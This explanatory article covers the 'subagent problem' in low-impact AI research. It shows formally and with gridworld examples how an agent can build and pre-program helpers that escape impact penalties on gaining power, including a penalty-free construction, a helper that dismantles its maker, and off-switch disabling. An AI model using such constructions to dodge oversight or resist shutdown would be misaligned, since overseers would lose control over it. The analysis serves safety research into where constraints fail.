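# Which safety constraints survive when an AI agent delegates to agents it creates

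## Agents, helpers and three kinds of constraint

In AI safety research, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A safety constraint is a limit that designers place on those choices, such as a rule that the agent must not gain too much power or must stay open to correction. Designers usually write such limits with one agent in mind. But an agent that can plan may also build, copy, train or instruct other agents to act for it. These are its helpers, which much of the literature calls "subagents". A limit on the original agent does not necessarily limit its helpers.

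Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, describes a robot in a very long corridor that earns a reward for pressing a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the wall hold glowing squares, and reaching one permanently gives the robot the power to teleport anywhere. In this toy world, that counts as becoming very powerful, which the designers want to prevent. They add a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting, and they penalise the robot whenever an action changes how soon it could get there. The robot starts two moves from the nearest glowing square. If the penalty is heavy enough, it zigzags slightly down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest square, and never teleports.

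Now Armstrong leaves some parts within the robot's reach. The robot builds a second robot beside it, without moving nearer to or further from a glowing square, and then does nothing. The second robot walks into an alcove, acquires the power, teleports to the blue button and presses it. If the reward requires the first robot to be there, the second can carry the first. The penalty stays at zero because it depends on what the first robot could do, which never changes. Building the helper is worthwhile as long as the walk would take about three turns longer than the construction.

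### The formal setting

Work on this problem mostly uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each turn the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the two determine the probabilities of the next state. One of the actions, written $\varnothing$, is to do nothing. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking an action in every state. A reward function assigns a number to what happens each turn, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so a reward of 1 arriving $n$ turns from now counts as $\gamma^n$.

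Write $v_k(s,\pi)$ for the discounted reward that the agent can expect on goal $k$ if it starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The best it could do is then

$$V_k(s) = \max_{\pi} v_k(s,\pi).$$

This formally represents the agent's ability to achieve goal $k$ if it tried, whether or not it ever will. In the corridor, a robot that is $d$ moves from a glowing square needs $d$ turns to get there and one more to teleport to the red button, so its value for the red-button goal is $\gamma^{d+1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 0.729 from two moves away and 0.81 from one. Taking that one step towards the alcove raises the robot's ability by 0.081, and the penalty responds to that rise even though the robot has no use for the red button.

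The agent's full objective is its task reward $R_0$ minus a weight $\lambda$ times an impact penalty $D$, which grows as the world, or the agent's power, departs from a reference state. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted the task reward bounded and the penalty unbounded, so that no task reward could outweigh the penalty for a large enough impact. They also doubted that anyone could find the right weight by trial and error. A designer might lower it a million times while the agent does nothing, and the next reduction might make the agent "dangerous" without it ever having been "safe and useful".

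Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave a general form that covers several proposals at once. With a small change of sign it reads

$$D(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_k w_k\, f\big(V_k(s_t) - V_k(s'_t)\big).$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state at turn $t$, $s'_t$ is the reference state, or baseline, and the $w_k$ are weights on the goals. The difference inside the brackets is the agent's excess power, meaning how much better it could achieve goal $k$ now than from the baseline. A designer has to choose the baseline, the measure of value $V_k$, and the function $f$ that turns a difference into a penalty.

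The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but it works badly when things other than the agent change the environment. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a diner eats a dish off a conveyor belt. Eating the dish irreversibly changes the world from its starting state, so the agent has a reason to snatch the dish away first. The inaction baseline, which is the state that would exist had the agent done nothing since the start, removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. For example, a robot may be rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The robot collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing.

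To avoid this, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing on its last turn only. Each action is then penalized only once, and the corridor robot can stand idle without penalty. A one-turn comparison misses delayed effects, such as a vase set down on a belt that will break it two turns later. Both groups therefore use inaction rollouts. They project what would follow from the actual state and from the baseline if the agent did nothing for some further turns, and compare the results.

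### Three penalty measures

Twenty billion questions, proposed by Armstrong and Levinstein, uses an enormous list of unrelated facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent estimates the probability of each combination of values given that somebody switched it on and given that nobody did. The penalty is the largest gap between the two estimates for any combination. In the general form, features of the world replace $V_k$, so the penalty does not measure ability.

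Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability. The reachability of a state is the value $V_k$ for the goal of reaching it, so it is higher when the agent would need fewer turns. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline, with gains counted as zero. Because of this averaging, breaking a hundred vases gets a larger penalty than breaking one. A simple test of whether the agent can return to the baseline does not make this distinction.

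Attainable utility, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$ and adds up the absolute changes in how well the agent could do at each:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \big|.$$

The quantity $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and then pursuing $R_i$ as well as possible. The auxiliary functions need not resemble anything the designers care about. Turner and colleagues drew them at random when testing the method in gridworlds (small worlds made of squares), and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the measure from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ while the agent runs.

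When an agent has helpers, the important difference between penalties is whose abilities they refer to. In relative reachability and attainable utility, the maximum inside $V_k$ is taken over the policies of one particular agent. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, classes both as "indexical" or, more plainly, agent-indexed penalties. Twenty billion questions is a "non-indexical" or outcome penalty, which depends on the state of the world regardless of who caused it.

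### Preserving, forbidding and holding constant

The function $f$ decides what kind of constraint the agent is under. Let $x$ be its excess power on some goal.

| Constraint | $f(x)$ | What costs the agent | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To preserve an ability | $\max(0,-x)$ | losing power | relative reachability |
| Forbidding an ability | $\max(0,x)$ | gaining power | attainable utility, counting gains only |
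| Holding an ability constant | $\lvert x\rvert$ | any change in power | attainable utility |

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the choice of $f$ is separate from the choice of value measure, so a designer could just as well penalise every change in reachability. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute value because an agent that hides from its operators to avoid deactivation ends up more able to earn its auxiliary rewards than a deactivated one, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise this gain.

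A penalty lowers an agent's reward for an act but does not prohibit it. Krakovna and colleagues intended this, because a flat rule against irreversible acts would stop an agent from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. When the penalty's weight is large compared with any reward the task can give, though, the penalty works much like a prohibition, and the word "constraint" fits only in that case.

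A ban on an ability is easy to confuse with a ban on an act. A bank can tell a clerk never to open the vault, or it can make sure the clerk never learns the combination. Under the first rule, the clerk may still be able to open the vault. In the notation above, a ban on the act limits $v_k(s,\pi)$ for the policy the agent follows, while a ban on the ability limits $V_k(s)$, the maximum over every policy it might follow. Since $v_k(s,\pi)$ can never exceed $V_k(s)$, the ban on the ability is stricter for a lone agent. It also takes effect earlier. The corridor robot is penalised for each step towards the alcove, long before it could teleport, whereas a ban on teleporting would have no effect until it could. With a suitable helper, the agent can reduce the stricter ban to roughly the weaker one, and the proof of this is the central formal result on the subject.

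### Helpers that obey and helpers that do not

Not every helper lets its maker evade the penalty. If the helper will carry out the maker's orders, then giving an order is one of the maker's own policies. The maximum in $V_k$ includes that policy, so the maker's measured power rises with everything the helper becomes able to do. If the helper instead runs on a program that nothing the maker does will alter, its powers don't count towards the maker's $V_k$, except where the maker could get what it wants just by waiting for the helper to deliver it. Naiff and Goel therefore limit the loophole to helpers that are not under their maker's control when they begin to act. To evade the penalty, the maker has to settle the helper's behaviour in advance and then give up control. The helper need not be a machine, since, as Naiff and Goel note, an agent could persuade a human to do the work.

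Contracts and current software both have versions of this. Economists call the person on whose behalf another acts the principal. A homeowner who hires a builder is a principal, and if the builder brings in an electrician, the homeowner may have no agreement with the electrician. Among language models, the maker is often an orchestrator, a model instance that divides a task and assigns the parts to other instances. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these tools, defines the helper in this pattern as a separate agent with a fresh context (the text a model has in front of it) that solves one problem and returns the answer. Orchestrators use helpers mostly to save space in their own context. Willison's *Subagents* explains that context limits generally top out at around a million tokens, or word fragments, and that benchmarks frequently report better results below 200,000.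 *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) also values helpers more for what they keep out of the orchestrator's context than for any gain in speed. Such helpers take orders, so they sit nearer the obedient end. But because a helper starts with a fresh context, a restriction the user gave the orchestrator reaches it only if the orchestrator passes it on, or if the model's training or the surrounding software already supplies it.

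### Why "do not create helpers" is hard to write down

The simplest fix would be to forbid the agent to make helpers. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong (2015) wanted such a rule because many other limits depend on it. If designers limit an agent's computer cycles or energy, it can use them to build a helper that has no such limits. But he could not write the rule, because "helper" is hard to define. Armstrong asks whether it covers a corporation, an employee, a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate, or an idea that spreads through the human population and changes what people do. It can even be unclear whether something is a computer, since a pile of rocks with water running through it might be conceptual art or a slow computer.

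Armstrong's best attempt at a definition was that helpers are reactive intelligences able to plan. One could then look for them by their effects. A meteor on course for Earth should greatly affect the future unless some intelligence is there to divert it. Armstrong gives two ways for this test to fail. The agent can program its helpers not to react in whatever way the definition specifies. Or the meteor may carry an alien agent that will take over the solar system only if it detects no helper on Earth, in which case the test gives the reverse of the right answer. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong (2016) argues more generally that an imperfect definition encourages the agent to build something just outside it. There he tries grading a robot by how much information processing it does, from picking a door at random to acting under the full control of a superintelligence, but he still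 expects the attempt to fail "without something more".

A designer might accept a rough list of helpers and try to extend the ability ban to everything on it. The designer would then have to work out what each helper could achieve at goal $k$ if it pursued $k$. Armstrong objects with an example in which the agent wants a blue button pressed at the end of a corridor, and the way there runs close by a red button that the agent must not become able to press. The agent could use a robot that simply goes straight ahead, or a boulder rolling down the corridor. It makes no sense to ask whether the boulder could have turned aside and pressed the red button, because its momentum and the laws of physics fix its path. The robot's program and the laws of physics fix the robot's path in the same way, so the question makes no more sense for the robot. The agent could have written a different program or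 aimed the boulder elsewhere, but it lost that option once it released the robot or the boulder.

Later definitions of an agent are relevant here but don't settle the question. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose, roughly, that a system is an agent if it would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. The boulder plainly fails that test. A robot with a fixed program seems to fail it too, at least once it has been built, and a maker trying to escape an ability ban would choose exactly that kind of robot. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent can't be determined from the system alone, because it depends on prior choices about where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to use, and what counts as having a goal or adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy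 Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, and instead proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with agency possible only in the highest. A designer who wants to limit power today has no settled definition to use, so an agent-indexed penalty has to refer to the maker alone and can constrain the helper only through the maker's own $V_k$.

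## Why a duty to keep an ability carries over and a ban on having it does not

In February 2020, Armstrong worked out when a limit on the maker's $V_k$ also holds for the maker and the helper together, for penalties that use the inaction baseline. If the penalty is on losses of ability, the limit holds for the pair as well. If it is on gains, the pair can become far more powerful than the limit on the maker would suggest. If it is on changes in either direction, only the protection against losses carries over. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) explains the same cases with gridworlds and pictures.

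### The agent's excess power and the pair's

Suppose an agent $A$ has built and programmed a helper $S$. The helper's behaviour can depend on what the agent does, so we write $\sigma(\pi)$ for the policy that the helper will follow if the agent follows policy $\pi$. If the helper is obedient, $\sigma(\pi)$ changes with the orders in $\pi$. If it is a robot that walks straight ahead whatever the agent does, $\sigma(\pi)$ is the same for every $\pi$.

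The agent's excess power on goal $k$ is the most it could achieve, given how the helper would respond, minus the baseline value:

$$P^{A}_k(s_t) = \max_{\pi}\; v_k\big(s_t, [\pi, \sigma(\pi)]\big) - V_k(s'_t).$$

The square brackets mean that the two policies run side by side. The agent picks $\pi$, and the helper's program determines the other policy. No helper exists in the baseline state $s'_t$, and $V_k(s'_t)$ is a constant that the agent can no longer change.

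The pair's excess power drops the restriction to the helper's program:

$$P^{A,S}_k(s_t) = \max_{\pi,\,\rho}\; v_k\big(s_t, [\pi, \rho]\big) - V_k(s'_t).$$

Here $\rho$ ranges over every policy the helper could physically carry out. The formula gives how far the agent and the helper could push goal $k$ above the baseline if both pursued only that goal. A designer worried about power would like to limit this number, but can't include it in the penalty without defining "helper".

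The pair's excess power is never smaller than the agent's. Whichever $\pi$ is best for the agent, the combination $[\pi, \sigma(\pi)]$ is also available to the pair, and a maximum over a larger set can't be lower. Adding more helpers, or helpers built by helpers, enlarges the set again, so the same argument covers them.

A third quantity is what the two in fact achieve at goal $k$. If $\pi_A$ is the policy the agent really follows, this is $v_k(s_t,[\pi_A,\sigma(\pi_A)])$, and it can't exceed the best the agent could do. So the three values always come in the same order:

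$$v_k\big(s_t,[\pi_A,\sigma(\pi_A)]\big) \;\le\; \max_{\pi} v_k\big(s_t,[\pi,\sigma(\pi)]\big) \;\le\; \max_{\pi,\rho} v_k\big(s_t,[\pi,\rho]\big).$$

What the pair actually achieves is at most what the agent could achieve, which is at most what the pair could achieve. Most of the result follows from this ordering. The penalty applies to what the agent could achieve. A floor on the agent's ability is therefore also a floor on the pair's. A ceiling on the agent's ability also limits what the pair actually achieves, but the pair's ability may exceed that ceiling by any amount.

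Armstrong's criterion for success compares penalties. Let $D^A$ be the penalty computed from the agent's excess power, and $D^{A,S}$ the same formula with the pair's excess power in its place. The penalty extends successfully if

$$D^{A,S} \le D^{A}.$$

When this holds, an agent that keeps its own penalty low also keeps the pair's penalty at least as low, and the designers don't have to define "helper".

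### Losses, gains and both

These numbers are invented for illustration. The only goal has weight 1 and a baseline value of 0.5. The agent could reach 0.5 given its helper's program, and the pair could reach 0.9 if both tried. With the policies they actually follow, they reach 0.2. The agent's excess power is therefore 0 and the pair's is 0.4, while the actual result is 0.3 below the baseline.

The first case is a penalty on losses only, $f(x)=\max(0,-x)$, which never rises as $x$ rises. Since the pair's excess power is at least the agent's, the pair's penalty is no larger than the agent's on every goal. Adding up over goals with non-negative weights preserves this inequality, so the penalty extends to the pair. In the illustration both penalties are 0. They differ if the agent has weakened itself so that it could reach only 0.3. Its penalty is then 0.2, while the pair, still able to reach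 0.9, would have a penalty of 0. The penalty also covers a helper that would get in the agent's way, because the obstruction is part of $\sigma$ and lowers the agent's own maximum.

A penalty on gains only, $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, never falls as $x$ rises, so the inequality reverses and the pair's penalty is at least as large as the agent's. In the illustration, the agent's penalty is 0 and the pair's would be 0.4. If the penalty's weight $\lambda$ were 100, the designers would want to deduct 40 from the agent's reward but would deduct nothing. The agent's penalty, however low, puts no upper limit on the pair's.

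The ban on having an ability still works as a weaker ban on using it. Let $d^A$ be $D^A$ with the agent's maximum replaced by the value that the pair actually achieves. That value can't exceed the maximum, so $d^A \le D^A$. An agent that avoids the penalty therefore also avoids pushing goal $k$ above the baseline in practice, with or without help.

The absolute value is the sum of the other two functions, $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$, so a penalty on all changes splits into a part for gains and a part for losses. Putting the two earlier inequalities together gives

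$$d^{A}_{\text{gains}} + D^{A,S}_{\text{losses}} \;\le\; D^{A}_{|\cdot|}.$$

The agent's penalty still stops the pair from becoming too weak to achieve goal $k$ if both tried. If the pair becomes more able to achieve $k$, the penalty limits only what the pair actually does. In the illustration, both terms on the left are 0, even though the pair's ability is 0.4 above the level the designers wanted to hold constant.

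The table applies each version of $f$ to all three values.

| $f$ | What the agent could reach (0.5) | What the pair could reach (0.9) | What they actually reach (0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losses only | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gains only | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Absolute value | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The agent is penalized only by the amounts in the first column of numbers, which are all zero. The 0.3 in the top row illustrates that a duty to preserve an ability does not require using it. The pair has let goal $k$ fall well below its baseline value but incurs no penalty, because the agent could still bring it back to 0.5 if it tried.

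### What remains of the ban on gaining power

In one of Armstrong's gridworlds, a robot earns its reward when any robot first reaches a blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could get a red button pressed. The robot starts eight moves from the red button. A short corridor leads to the blue button in nine turns but passes close to the red one. A winding corridor takes 28 turns and never comes within eight moves of the red button. If the robot is heavily penalized for becoming able to get the red button pressed sooner, it takes the winding corridor, which reduces its reward from about 0.39 to 0.05 at a discount factor of 0.9.

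The robot can do better by building a helper that walks down the short corridor, as long as construction takes fewer than 19 turns. When the helper is right next to the red button, a penalty based on the helper's ability would use a value of 0.9, since the helper could press the button in one move. The robot's value is still $0.9^8$, or about 0.43, because the robot is eight moves away and the helper won't take orders. In a variant without a one-way door near the blue button, even the winding corridor eventually brings the robot within eight moves of the red button. The robot would then be penalized on either route, but it would incur no penalty if it stayed at its base and a helper went instead.

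The remaining limit on what the agent and its helper actually do has an effect when the red button lies across the short corridor, where any robot taking that route must step on it. If the agent sends an independent helper down this corridor, the agent's own value for the red-button goal climbs towards 1, because it only has to wait for the helper to press the button. The penalty rises with that value, so the helper has to go the long way round.

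Armstrong then changes the goal so that it gives a reward only when a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The helper can now go straight across without penalty if it pauses on the button for one extra turn, which earns no reward. The agent would be penalized for doing the same. As it approaches the button, it becomes able to score higher on the changed goal, and the penalty depends on the highest score it could achieve, even if it intends to wait the extra turn.

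In the comments under *Appendix*, a reader suggested that this happens because the agent imagines changing its own goals when it computes the penalty, but treats the helper as a known quantity. Armstrong agreed that this was part of it. He added that the helper can have the same goal as its maker, including the penalty, and still be much freer, because the penalty term refers to the first agent. Copying the penalty word for word doesn't restrict the helper as much as its maker unless the copy refers to the helper's own ability.

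A reader of the illustrated version concluded that an agent wanting to achieve one of the penalised goals can build a helper slightly worse at it than itself and release it. In the numerical illustration, the agent and its helper could raise the goal's actual result from 0.2 to 0.5 without penalty. Armstrong compares the remaining limit to the "twenty billion questions" penalty, which uses a list of facts meant to be sensitive to almost any attempt by an AI to expand its influence. The auxiliary goals in attainable utility need not have this property. A helper might become very powerful without noticeably raising the value actually achieved on any of them, and by then it could control those values too.

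The problem can arise without a helper. The penalty depends on the agent's possible future actions, so the agent can lower it by making some of those actions impossible. In the original gridworld, a robot that makes itself unable to turn while walking can go straight down the short corridor, because it can no longer step aside onto the red button. This shrinks the set of policies over which $V_k$ is maximized. If the robot left itself only one policy, $V_k$ would equal $v_k$, and a ban on the ability would be the same as a ban on the act. A helper with a fixed program lets the agent choose more precisely which possibilities to close off, while keeping its own abilities.

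### Keeping an ability that nobody uses

A penalty on losses resists this trick, since an agent that closes off its own options loses ability and is penalised for it. Armstrong tests this penalty in a gridworld where the red button is off to one side and the agent must not become less able to reach it. If the agent stays intact at its base and sends a separate robot to the blue button, its own ability is unchanged, so it incurs no penalty. To find a case where delegation does incur one, he removes the helper's legs, so that the agent has to give up its own legs.

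Without legs, the agent can't reach the red button, so its value for that goal falls. An independent helper can't restore that value. The agent's value stays below the baseline if the helper doesn't reach the button in time. If the helper does reach it, the value drops to zero afterwards because the button works only once, and the penalties keep adding up.

An agent can satisfy the duty to preserve the ability with a helper that still takes orders. The agent can't walk, but it can say "go to the red button", and this counts as one of its policies as long as the helper is close enough. The agent then orders the helper past the red button to the blue one. No robot ever presses the red button, and none has to, because the duty only requires that the agent be able to give the order.

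*Appendix* contains a more alarming version with the teleporting helper and a penalty on changes in both directions. The helper commits to teleporting to the red button in two turns if its maker ever asks, then dismantles its maker. The maker never asks, but because it still could, its ability counts as intact under the penalty. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the agent's number, and so the pair's, won't fall below the baseline. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent is physically unharmed or that anyone will ever use the ability.

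An agent can evade a limit on gains in ability by creating a helper it doesn't control, and satisfy a limit on losses by creating one it does. A penalty on both requires a helper somewhere in between. Armstrong compares this to someone who has to keep little cash in hand but must always be able to get more, and who therefore spends the cash and keeps a bank card. In the gridworld where only the helper has legs, the helper has to go to the red button when ordered, but take exactly as many turns as the agent would have needed at the start, so that the agent's ability stays at the baseline.

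With many goals, the helper would have to respond correctly to an order for each one, which Armstrong concedes is a lot of constraints. He still expects a capable agent to manage, partly because it has far more actions available than a gridworld robot and partly because it doesn't need a penalty of zero. Almost anything useful the agent does will probably trigger some penalty, so a helper is worth building as long as it reduces the total. The three-case result doesn't depend on this judgement about capable agents.

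The duty to keep an ability carries over, but it has a further weakness. Naiff and Goel accept that helpers don't directly break penalties based on reachability, but argue that helpers let the agent gain power, which weakens those penalties anyway. A sufficiently powerful agent can make large changes to the world and still be able to achieve everything on its list. Suppose, in the numerical illustration, that the helper obeys, so the agent's own value rises to 0.9. The two can then do damage that brings it back down to 0.5 before a penalty on losses reduces the agent's reward. The constraint still formally holds, but it permits more change than before.

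### The form of the penalty and the measure of value

Armstrong thought the opposite pattern would have been better for low impact. Designers of low-impact agents mostly fear an agent that becomes too powerful, but a helper undermines the restriction on gaining power. The restriction on losing power survives, though an agent that becomes too weak is usually a smaller worry.

In his summary tables in *Subagents and impact measures*, he applies this to the two best-known agent-indexed measures. He considers whether the agent could build a suitable helper and whether that helper would neutralise the penalty.

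| Measure | What it penalises | Could the agent build the helper? | Penalty neutralised, inaction baseline | Penalty neutralised, stepwise inaction baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative reachability | Losses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Gains and losses | Probably | Mostly | Yes |

"Mostly" means that the limit on gains fails but the limit on losses still holds. Armstrong concluded that helpers undermine the spirit of attainable utility much more than the spirit of relative reachability. Attainable utility was meant to control an agent by limiting its power. Relative reachability was meant to keep many states within the agent's reach, and the agent can still reach them when it has helpers.

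The table can give the impression that reachability is the safer thing to measure. A commenter under the tables drew a similar conclusion, suggesting that designers could avoid the helper problem in attainable utility by replacing its reward functions with one for each state, worth 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The suggestion relied on a result from Krakovna and colleagues, who had shown that these reward functions turn attainable utility into a reachability measure, at least when the agent can't return to a state within the same episode. The commenter added that partial observability might complicate matters, since a real agent would be minimising changes in its beliefs about what it can reach.

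Armstrong replied that the two measures have formally the same problem with excess power. They differ in practice because attainable utility is meant to keep power low and relative reachability is meant to keep it high. The derivation supports him. It assumes only that $V_k$ is a maximum over the agent's policies, and the rest depends on whether $f$ rises or falls. If goal $k$ in the illustration is "reach state $s$", then 0.5 and 0.9 are reachabilities, and under the absolute value the pair still gains 0.4 without penalty. To get the immunity that relative reachability has, designers would also have to change $f$ so that it stops penalising gains. That change would itself remove the limit on power that a helper could otherwise undermine.

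Without a penalty on gains, an agent may disable its off switch even when there is no helper. Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in a gridworld where the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the loss-only versions of both relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the absolute-value versions. The result again depended on the choice of $f$, not on the value measure. Turner and colleagues had chosen the absolute value because it penalizes gains, and avoiding shutdown counts as one. The finding depends on how shutdown works, and it doesn't hold in another test environment, where interruption leaves the agent stuck in place while the episode continues.

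Designers who use the inaction baseline may need the penalty on gains to discourage a lone agent from disabling its off switch. But an agent that can build helpers has less reason to disable the switch, because it can let people shut it down, as they would have in the baseline, while a helper outside the penalty finishes the job.

### Whose ability the constraint preserves

Even where the constraint carries over perfectly, it preserves only the agent's own ability to achieve goals. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) makes this criticism of earlier work on side effects, including relative reachability and attainable utility. In the paper's gridworld, several agents share a toolshed. One agent could take a tool, finish with it early and carry it around for the rest of its shift. This would leave the others unable to do their work without reducing that agent's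 own abilities.

They propose adding other agents' expected future reward to the acting agent's own. One version counts only harm. If $V$ is a possible value function for somebody else, $s_0$ the starting state and $s'$ the state in which the acting agent finishes, the agent receives a bonus proportional to

$$\sum_{V} P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'), V(s_0)\big).$$

The bonus falls if the agent leaves others worse off than at the start, but doesn't rise if it leaves them better off. Like relative reachability, this penalizes losses, but it counts the losses of other agents. A helper that keeps the tool would therefore lower the bonus as much as a maker that keeps it, provided the value functions take account of the helper. That condition may not hold in the basic setting, where the acting agent finishes before the others begin and the designers supply the value functions in advance. A helper that kept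 working afterwards could invalidate those functions.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, likewise object that both standard measures take the agent's perspective. They instead measure a person's power by the goals the person could attain. For each possible goal, they compute a discounted probability that the person reaches it, using a model of how people behave when they pursue that goal. They describe this as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. They combine the probabilities on a logarithmic scale, so a person who can choose with certainty among $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power.

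Suppose a person can choose between two rooms and a robot takes the only key to one of them. The person's power falls from one bit to zero. The robot can still enter both rooms, so a penalty on the robot's own loss of ability stays at zero. If a helper takes the key instead and will hand it over when the robot asks, the robot's ability is again intact, and the theorem correctly implies that the pair has lost nothing. The person is locked out of that room in both cases. The measure of the person's power would fall whichever machine held the key, as long as the robot's model of the world included the helper.

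### What the result assumes

The proof assumes that the agent can compute the maximum correctly. Under partial observability, the agent has to compute it from its beliefs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a belief-based version of attainable utility, together with a separate requirement that spawned agents inherit their maker's values. The ordering of the three values still holds if all three are computed from the same beliefs, but they are then estimates. An agent that wrongly expects its helper to obey could lose an ability while its penalty stays at zero. How reliably a duty to keep an ability carries over therefore depends on how well the agent knows the helper it has made.

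The choice of baseline matters even more. Under the inaction baseline, $V_k(s'_t)$ comes from a world with no helper in it, and the same constant appears in the agent's excess power and the pair's. The stepwise inaction baseline restarts from the latest actual state, so it includes the helper once the helper exists. An agent that does nothing is then always in its baseline state, so its penalty is zero for every choice of $f$, even if its helper takes away its abilities one turn at a time. This is why the last column of Armstrong's table has a "yes" even for relative reachability.

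All the inequalities apply to a helper that already exists. Building one takes materials and time, and the work may change what the agent could achieve, for instance if the agent puts the new robot down in its own path. The table's entry for attainable utility includes "probably" because the agent may incur a penalty before the helper is finished.

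## How a helper can be built and steered without raising the penalty

The loophole would matter little if building a helper always incurred a heavy penalty, so Armstrong worked through the construction turn by turn in the gridworld with the blue and red buttons.

The robot in that world moves one square per turn, never diagonally, and it can also speak or do nothing. It can handle objects in the eight squares around it, and the three parts of a second robot lie just to its west. Without a helper, the robot's value for the red-button goal depends only on its walking distance to the button. At its base, 8 moves away, that value is $\gamma^8$, or 0.430 with $\gamma = 0.9$. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, a step towards the red button incurs a penalty of $\gamma^7 - \gamma^8 = 0.048$, and a step away incurs $\gamma^8 - \gamma^9 = 0.043$. Handling objects from where it stands incurs no penalty,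 provided the quickest route to the button stays the same length.

### Assembly, program, legs

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the robot builds the helper without legs, programs it, and only then attaches the legs and switches it on. Armstrong considers many positions for the red button to check that the trick doesn't depend on the map. The hardest case is a button diagonally next to the robot and right beside the half-built helper. The robot needs two turns to reach the button. Using the helper would take at least as long, with one turn to finish it and another for it to step onto the button. Walking there is therefore still a best policy for the robot, and its value is unchanged. The one exception he makes is a helper assembled on top of the button.

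The program tells the helper to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the maker wants. Installing it in a legless machine doesn't change any route, and neither does attaching the legs, because a motionless helper can't press the button or get in the way. From the next turn on, the maker does nothing and the penalty is zero.

Keeping the helper still for two turns is not quite enough if the button is far away, because the helper could still interfere with the rest of the maker's walk. Armstrong's general version makes the helper's behaviour conditional. If the maker tries to maximise the red-button goal, the helper assists or obstructs it just enough to keep the goal's value where it was. Once it is clear that the maker is doing something else, the helper is free to act.

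For attainable utility, the argument can be written with the Q-values in the penalty. Suppose that one action, $a_{\text{build}}$, brings the helper into existence, and that the helper can see which policy the maker adopts next. If the maker switches to maximising auxiliary reward $R_i$, the helper takes itself apart. The quantity $Q_{R_i}(s, a_{\text{build}})$ is by definition the value of building the helper *and then maximising $R_i$*, which is exactly the case in which the helper disappears. So

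$$Q_{R_i}(s, a_{\text{build}}) = Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing),$$

and the penalty for building is zero on every auxiliary reward at once. The maker never does switch to maximising $R_i$, so the helper never takes itself apart.

The construction also requires that the free helper deliver no more of any $R_i$ than the maker could have obtained without it. Otherwise the maker could best maximise $R_i$ by leaving the helper running, and the maker's measured ability would rise. Self-destruction is optional, because a helper that could either greatly assist or greatly hinder the maker can presumably also do something in between that leaves the maker's value unchanged. Armstrong would be surprised if it couldn't.

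The order of the steps matters. If the maker first built a general-purpose robot that was easy to reprogram, it could then program the robot to run to the red button, and the maker's value would include that option. To avoid this, the maker has to settle the policy early, make it hard to change, and build the robot around it.

One reader objected that the program is circular, because the helper's behaviour depends on whether the maker is maximising $R$, but which action maximises $R$ depends on how the helper will behave. Armstrong replied that the maker wrote the program and so knows how the helper will react, and that the helper could run the same calculation or have access to the maker's internal workings. A much simpler arrangement, in which the helper doesn't have to understand anything about rewards, also works in the gridworld. If the helper gets out of the way whenever the maker starts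 moving, walking to the red button is clearly the maker's best policy for maximising $R$, and any other behaviour shows that the maker isn't pursuing that goal.

Another objection is that building a helper could use up scarce parts and so incur a large penalty. An agent might get most of its ability to earn auxiliary rewards from being able to build a simple machine devoted to each one. If it spent the parts on one powerful general helper instead, its value for every auxiliary reward would fall. Armstrong answered that the helper can share its maker's whole objective, including a penalty term that refers to the maker. The helper then has its own reason to restore the maker's measured ability, and it can build more machines if that requires them. This argument assumes that the helper is capable enough to do so. The objection would be stronger in a world that contained only three robot parts.

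### Why waiting sets every penalty to zero

Once the helper is running, the stepwise inaction baseline fails completely. In a deterministic world, the actual state always matches the baseline when the maker waits, so the maker's penalty is zero whatever the helper did that turn.

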